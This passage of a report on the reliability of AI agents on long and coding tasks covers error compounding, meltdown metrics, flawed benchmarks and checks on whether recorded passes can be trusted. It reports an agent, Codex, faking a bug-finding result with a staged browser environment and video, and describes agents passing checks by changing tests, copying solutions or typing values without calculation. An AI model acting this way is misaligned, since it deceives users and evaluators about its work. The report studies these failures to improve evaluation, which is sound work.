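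Self-conditioning would make recovery more valuable. Suppose the agent with a 2% error rate and a 20% recovery rate keeps its first error in its context, and this triples its error rate from then on. The long-run share of runs on course then falls from 91% to 77%. An agent that also removed the record of its error would return to 91%. The reasoning models in Zhao's experiments nevertheless did worse on longer chains, so resisting the influence of earlier errors doesn't solve every problem with long tasks.

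### What derailment looks like

An agent that has lost track of its task may call the same tool repeatedly, contradict what it observed earlier or invent tool results. Vending-Bench, a 2025 test of long-term coherence in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, runs long enough for such failures to develop. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tried to detect them automatically. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, which would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Three attempts per task in each of two scaffolds produced 23,392 runs.

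With the basic scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of work. With credit for partly finished work, software scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that took a person 45 to 60 minutes often needed just four to eight tool calls, so the agent had few chances to make a mistake.

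Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if every step had the same independent chance of failure, but their figures give this little support. They treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as about four times as long as the shortest kind, so with a constant failure rate, a model's success rate on it should be its short-task rate to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B did worse, with 22% instead of the predicted 33%. But eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and the average was 50.5%, compared with the 34% implied by the average short-task rate.

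They also note that as tasks got longer, more runs ended before the first part was complete. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign that agents persist in their errors, but it could equally mean that long tasks are harder from the start, as they were in Zhao's chains.

The detection method uses entropy to measure the variety of tools in the last five calls. If p is the share of those calls that went to a particular tool, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all the tools. It is 0 when all five calls went to one tool and about 2.3 when they went to five different ones. A run counts as a "meltdown" once the entropy is above 1.711 and higher than it was five steps earlier.

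| Model | Success on the longest tasks | Meltdowns on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.8% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 4% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 66.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 0% |

Two of the strongest models had by far the most meltdowns. Khanal and colleagues suggest this is because strong models attempt ambitious plans with many steps, which produce their best results when they work and chaos when they fail. Weak models, on this account, avoid chaos by following a shallow routine that never completes the task. If they are right, training a model to avoid meltdowns might also eliminate some of its best results.

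The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and the entropy measure is a poor guide to collapse. Over five calls, entropy can exceed 1.711 only if the agent has used at least four different tools. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, runs a command and writes a report would exceed that threshold. One that is stuck calling the same tool scores 0, although Khanal and colleagues name that behaviour as a cause of high entropy. Strong models may score higher simply because they get further with the work and so use more kinds of tool. Kimi K2.5 also succeeded as often as DeepSeek V3 with about a fifth as many meltdowns, so strong results evidently don't require frequent meltdowns.

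Another sign of ability that Khanal and colleagues describe, greater variance on long tasks, mostly follows from the models' success rates. For the top four models, the variance in results was about two and a half times as high on long tasks as on short ones, while for the weakest it was lower. Pass-or-fail results vary little when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. MiniMax's success rate fell from 93.9% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83.2% on the two longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, close to the measured 2.6.

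### Systematic and random errors

A long task can fail because the agent consistently pursues the wrong aim or because it makes different mistakes each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates these with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to give one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to switch between answers. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. Failures with high bias would look like a misaligned system working steadily towards the wrong goal, while failures with high variance would look like industrial accidents. The paper's title comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence increases. In an artificial environment built for the paper, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger.

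The measure has a weakness when results are simply right or wrong. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on that task it equals p, the success rate. An agent that had a 95% chance of solving each task would have an incoherence of 0.95, compared with 0.6 for Agent B and 0 for Agent A. Better models can therefore appear less coherent because they fail less often. A fair comparison has to hold success rates equal, and the paper reports a check that controls for task difficulty.

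Variance between runs can also hide consistency within a single run. An agent may choose at random between two readings of an instruction and then follow the wrong one for hundreds of steps. Across many runs this counts as variance, but each failed run looks like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Someone watching a single long run may not be able to tell an accident from a mistaken aim until it is too late for the distinction to be useful.

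Quality-control tests by Peng and colleagues showed that capable models still make systematic errors. Distinguishing these from random errors is still useful for choosing a remedy, because rerunning a task helps mainly with random errors.

### Checkpoints, fresh context and self-review

To recover from an error, an agent must notice it and then repair it. Some evidence suggests that models have improved at this. METR's original paper compared transcripts of about 30 failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with about 30 by a later model. The later agent was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. Both still had trouble when the environment gave no clear feedback.

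The experiment with false histories tests only whether earlier errors lead a model to make new ones. A reasoning model that added correctly to a wrong total had resisted the errors in its context, but its new total was still wrong. A coding agent would do the equivalent if it wrote sound new code on top of a faulty file.

Clearing an agent's context can reduce the errors caused by earlier mistakes that remain in it. When Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier history, models without reasoning showed much less self-conditioning. Asking the models to check their own answers helped only partly, and majority voting hardly lengthened the tasks they could complete. Resetting the context also improved results in most of the conversation tests described earlier.

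Khanal and colleagues' second scaffold, which let agents save observations to a notepad that appeared in the prompt at every step, worked less well. On the longer tasks, no model did better with it. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell by 0.14, and a Mistral model's fell by 0.13. The notes used up steps and filled the context, and a mistaken note would have stayed in the prompt until the end. The researchers propose saving the state of the work and starting a fresh context when a meltdown begins, but did not test this.

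Self-review can introduce errors as well as fix them. In the simple recovery model, a review at every step might double the recovery rate from 20% to 40%, but also lead the agent to wrongly change sound work at 2% of steps, doubling the error rate from 2% to 4%. The share of runs on course would then stay at 91%. A review helps only if it raises the recovery rate by a larger factor than the error rate. Tests, compilers and other outside checks are more likely to do this than a second look by the model that made the mistake.

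Splitting a long task into short ones does not help by itself, because every part has to succeed. Khanal and colleagues calculate that splitting would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8%, its rate on the longest tasks, towards 92.9%, its rate on the shortest. But with four parts at 92.9% each, the whole task would succeed 74% of the time, which is worse than not splitting it. If a checker caught every failure and the agent could retry each failed part once, the whole task would succeed 98% of the time.

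Checkpoints, saved states to which an agent can return, reduce the work that retries take, as saved copies did in the earlier three-stage example. The agent with a 2% chance of a fatal error at each of 50 steps needs an average of 137 steps of work for one success if it starts over after every failed run. If a perfect checker examines the work after every ten steps and sends the agent back to the last good checkpoint when it finds an error, the average falls to 61. If the checker missed one faulty ten-step block in ten, 90% of finished runs would still be correct, compared with 36% without any checks.

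These calculations assume that retries fail independently and that the agent has done nothing irreversible, such as sending an email. If the check that approved a saved state missed an error, an agent that returns to that state will build on the same error again.

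## How the reliability of coding agents is assessed

Coding agents are easier to check than most other agents because a computer can test a finished program within seconds. To assess one, a tester has to choose the tasks, keep the model and scaffold constant, set the number of runs, decide what counts as success and report how much the results vary. A mistake at any of these steps can make an agent look more or less consistent than it is.

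### Choosing the tasks

For about eighteen months, the usual test of coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 issues used in the 60,000-run study of chance variation. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier test and removed the unfair ones. The agent sees a real bug report and the project's code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. It succeeds if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

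OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress, OpenAI picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs per problem. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws.

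The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. Other tests covered features outside the task. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests checked fixes for three. The 138 problems were unusually hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed problems among them make up 16% of all 500, so an agent with no inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84%.

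Flawed tasks also distort measures of consistency. If a task requires an unstated name that no agent would guess, agents appear to fail it consistently. If an agent guesses the name in two runs out of five, it looks erratic, although its code may be equally good each time. According to Anthropic's testing guide, a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it 100 times out of 100.

Memorised answers can make a coding agent look more reliable than it is. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public projects, and every model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Given only a short hint, GPT-5.2 wrote out one Django fix almost exactly. An agent that has memorised a fix can repeat it in every run, but this is no evidence that it will be consistent on new bugs.

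OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review marked 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% must come from them. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and models may have passed others by using memorised answers.

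In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so nobody else can recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with a record of such verdicts, including a separate score for any cleaner subset.

Private tasks avoid the problem of memorised answers. Specific Labs licensed code from real businesses and set ten tasks for *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). In one, the agent must repair an invoicing system so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. Eight models attempted each task eight times, for 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%.

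Ten tasks are too few to rank these models. Claude succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 27 of its 80. Claude's score, taken as an estimate of how it would do on similar tasks, has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if all such tasks are equally hard for it, and about 15 if it solves each task either always or never. The tasks are also private, so outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited the public ones.

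### Fixing the model, the scaffold and the machine

A coding agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, therefore lists each combination of model, scaffold and settings as a separate agent in its coding index, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Specific Labs ran most models in their makers' own scaffolds because that is how companies use the models.

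Some published scores come from a model's best setting. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a results page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows each model's score at the level of reasoning effort where it scored highest. Choosing the highest of several scores favours those raised by chance. If three settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest will be 1.7 points too high on average.

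An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, which allowed each task exactly its recommended resources, 5.8% of runs failed because of the machine, as a brief spike in memory use was enough to stop a run. With no limits, only 0.5% failed this way, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

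Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway, and the success rate hardly changed. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing many software libraries, which uses up all the memory under strict limits. Others implement the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. The limit therefore affects which approach succeeds, and an agent that alternates between them will seem inconsistent only under strict limits.

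The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Scores on 227 problems, each run ten times, were 1.54 points higher with five times as much memory. Anthropic advises readers to distrust differences of less than 3 points between agents unless the testers have documented and matched the set-ups. Its engineers also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they did not measure the effect.

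Sometimes the model under test doesn't finish the run. The index from Artificial Analysis includes security work, which models and their providers often refuse. Some agents then switch to another model, often a less capable one, and the index scores the result like any other. If the provider's filter blocks a run completely, the testers repeat it up to ten times before recording a zero. A user who gives up after the first refusal would get worse results than the index reports.

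### Setting the number of runs

Most current assessments repeat each task, but few do so often enough to measure consistency well.

| Assessment | Tasks | Runs per task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | 322 | 3 | Average |
| FrontierCode 1.1, as shown by Epoch AI | 100 | 5 | Average |
| Real-SWE | 10 | 8 | Average |
| Anthropic's memory test on SWE-bench | 227 | 10 | Average |
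| OpenAI's check of SWE-bench Verified with o3 | 500 | 64 | Tasks not solved consistently |

An agent with inconsistent results on a task can look consistent if it is run only a few times. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task, three runs will all have the same result 28% of the time, compared with 9% for five runs and 2% for eight. Occasional failures are harder to find. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time will pass all three runs 73% of the time and all eight runs 43% of the time.

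AI laboratories repeat runs when they investigate a benchmark, as the last two rows show, and Anthropic's guide recommends several runs per task. Launch announcements can be far less informative. Ganhotra gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI announced with a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how it was checked, so readers could not tell whether the 4.6-point difference was meaningful.

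### Deciding what counts as success

A project may reject code that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written changes. About nine in ten had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after an adjustment for the strictness of the reviews.

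METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. The size of this gap is uncertain because the 68% baseline rests on only 47 human-written changes, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 80%.

Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's agents may do better.

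Human review also adds variation. If reviewers accept good work 68% of the time and each verdict is independent, an agent that produced good work in all five runs would have all five accepted only 15% of the time. A test of consistency therefore needs a consistent checker. In one part of the Artificial Analysis index, agents answer questions about a body of code, and a model judges their answers with five votes on every criterion.

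In the same part of the index, the pass rate depends heavily on how success is defined. This part has 124 questions and 1,306 criteria, about ten per question, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its question. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass 58% of the questions.

FrontierCode is designed to build the maintainers' judgement into the test. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition, the company that makes Devin, defines a pass as meeting every requirement that a maintainer would treat as essential. Artificial Analysis gives a run zero if it fails any of these requirements, and otherwise between 70% and 100%, depending on less important criteria. An average of 60% could therefore mean that 60% of runs were perfect and the rest failed, or that about 86% were barely acceptable and the rest failed.

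All these tests stop after one change, but real programs keep changing. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 problems that grow in stages, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files, then adds support for two more programming languages, more complex searches, automatic corrections and finally three further languages. At each stage, the agent starts with its own earlier code but no memory of writing it. An agent that wrote every part of the program specifically for Python will have to rewrite much of it later.

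None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best but passed all the tests at only 14.8% of stages. Each stage's tests include those from earlier stages, so one early mistake can cause a failure at every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for the current stage alone at 28.1% of stages, and the most basic tests at 66.8%.

The researchers also measured how far the code's complexity was concentrated in a few complicated functions, which they call erosion. Each function gets a weight:

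weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every "if" or loop. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a weight of 200. If the program's other ten functions each have a complexity of 2 and 25 lines, their combined weight is 100, so erosion is 200 out of 300, or 67%.

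Erosion rose over the stages in 77% of runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. Compared with 473 human-written Python projects, the agents' code was twice as eroded and contained 2.3 times as much redundancy. Asking the agents to write good code made the first version cleaner, but the code then got worse at the same rate.

These measures show drift that a single test cannot detect. Two agents may pass the same tests equally often, while one leaves code that is much harder to change. However, the measures do not prove that the decay caused the later failures, because the later stages may be harder.

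Tests are even less suitable for work such as planning a project, so Epoch AI grades some tasks by hand, using the standards it applies to its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

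The following month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer or competing models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored an average of 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The study used few tasks, and most weren't coding. Hand grading is also expensive, so it is hard to combine with many runs.

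### Checking whether a pass can be trusted

A recorded pass may come from a lucky run, a faulty grader or an agent that found the answer without doing the work. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, apply four checks to passes that a benchmark has already recorded:

- They run the benchmark's grader again on the saved result, to see whether it still passes.
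- They trace the values in the answer, to see whether the agent calculated them, read them from a permitted source or simply typed them in.
- They compare the agent's final report with the new grade, to see whether it claimed something false.
- They run the agent five times on the task, to see whether the score stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

A model helps with the second and third checks by labelling evidence, with three votes on each label, but fixed rules determine the verdicts.

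False claims matter because users often rely on an agent's own account of its work. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex named a change and supplied a video that appeared to show the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

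The researchers first tested five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks from many fields. Of the 50 tasks that every agent repeated, 18% to 46% changed band over five runs, depending on the agent. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6%) satisfied all four checks.

The 46% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is probably too high. In a separate set of runs on 87 tasks, including the same 50, only 25.3% of the tasks changed band. Five runs per task evidently give only a rough estimate of how many tasks have inconsistent results.

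The results on coding and other technical work come from the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Between 27% and 42% of these tasks switched between pass and fail over five runs. Of 180 recorded passes, 76 (42.2%) satisfied all four checks.

| Model | Recorded passes | Passes that failed in another run | Passes that survived all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 | 17 |
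| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 | 2 |

Inconsistency was the main reason for rejection. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 differed by only four passes in the recorded runs, but 34 of Opus's passes were repeated in every run, compared with 22 of Fable's. Fable 5.1 was also the least consistent model in the October coding test by Vrdoljak and colleagues.

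The remaining 58% of passes were not all false or lucky. The consistency check is strict because the other four runs must also pass, so an agent that solved a task 95% of the time would fail the check 19% of the time. The regrading check rejected 24 passes, but the researchers could not regrade eight of them because those tasks need a graphics chip. The other 16 failed when regraded. Grader errors may explain some of those failures, because Artificial Analysis found that Terminal-Bench's graders can produce different results for the same work.

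The check on how agents got their answers rejected few passes on Terminal-Bench but many on Agents' Last Exam, where 10 of 21 passes by GPT-5.6 Sol contained required values that the agent had copied or written without any visible calculation. Sediqin and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the agent intended to cheat. The check does not catch invented values that an agent writes through a program, or code written only to satisfy the tests.

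Artificial Analysis now checks for some of the same problems. On Terminal-Bench, a model reviews every passing run. A run scores zero if the agent changed the tests, obtained the published solution or gave a required value without calculating it.

### Reporting the spread

Suppose two coding agents each attempt the same 20 tasks five times. Agent X solves 12 tasks every time and never solves the others. Agent Y solves four tasks every time, solves 13 tasks three times out of five, and never solves the other three.

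| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 59% |
| Solved in all five runs (pass^5) | 60% | 20% |
| Solved at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 60% | 85% |

An index that averages the runs would show these agents as nearly equal. Artificial Analysis could reveal the difference without more testing, because three runs per task are enough to estimate pass^3, which would be 60% for Agent X and about 27% for Agent Y.

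Agent X is better for recurring unattended work, such as updating a program's components every night. It is dependable on 12 kinds of task and, as with Agent A, its owner can send other kinds elsewhere. Agent Y is equally dependable on only four kinds. But Agent X has no real advantage on a single new task of an unknown kind, because each agent has about a 60% chance of success.

Agent Y is the better choice where good tests allow retries. If each agent stops at its first success or after five failures, Agent Y solves 17 tasks and averages 1.9 runs per task. Agent X solves 12 and averages 2.6, because it uses all five runs on every task it cannot do. A company could also use both agents, since Agent Y must have solved at least five of the eight tasks that Agent X never solves and could take those over with tests and retries.

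Retries help only if bad work fails the tests. If maintainers would reject many of the programs that pass, as in METR's study, the 85% overstates how much usable code Agent Y produces.

Five runs are too few to establish an agent's reliability on a single task, because an agent that succeeds in all five could still have a true success rate of only 55%. The evidence is much stronger for Agent X's 12 good tasks taken together. It succeeded in all 60 runs, so its average success rate on those tasks is unlikely to be below 95%.

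### When a hosted model changes

Most people use leading models on a provider's servers, and the provider can change the service after a test without renaming the model. In the summer of 2026, Artificial Analysis attached a warning to one of the services in its coding index. According to the Korean version of the index page, *코딩 에이전트 벤치마크*, safety filters had been blocking more content on that service since the test, so a new user would get a different service from the one that was tested. *Coding Agent Benchmarks* now warns that providers can change both their filters and the models that take over after a refusal.

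Even a small change of this kind can greatly reduce consistency. Suppose a new filter stops 5% of Agent X's runs at random. Its average falls only from 60% to 57%, but its pass^5 falls from 60% to 46%. In practice, a filter would probably affect some tasks, such as those that involve security, much more than others.

Anthropic recommends checking for such changes by regularly repeating a set of tasks that the agent nearly always solves. Agent X's 12 good tasks would work well. With five runs of each, the new filter would have a 95% chance of causing at least one failure, and any failure would be a warning because there were none before. Agent Y's 13 unsteady tasks would be almost useless. Over 65 runs, the filter would reduce the expected number of successes from 39 to 37, but the actual number typically varies by about four through chance alone.

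A score can also change because the test has changed. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of its coding index between May and November 2026, and replaced or updated Terminal-Bench in three of them. With the latest update, it applied new graders to saved work, so an agent's score could change without the agent running again. Checking whether a model has changed requires keeping the tasks, graders, scaffold and machine the same. Server traffic may also affect results, so Anthropic suggests spreading the runs over several times and days.
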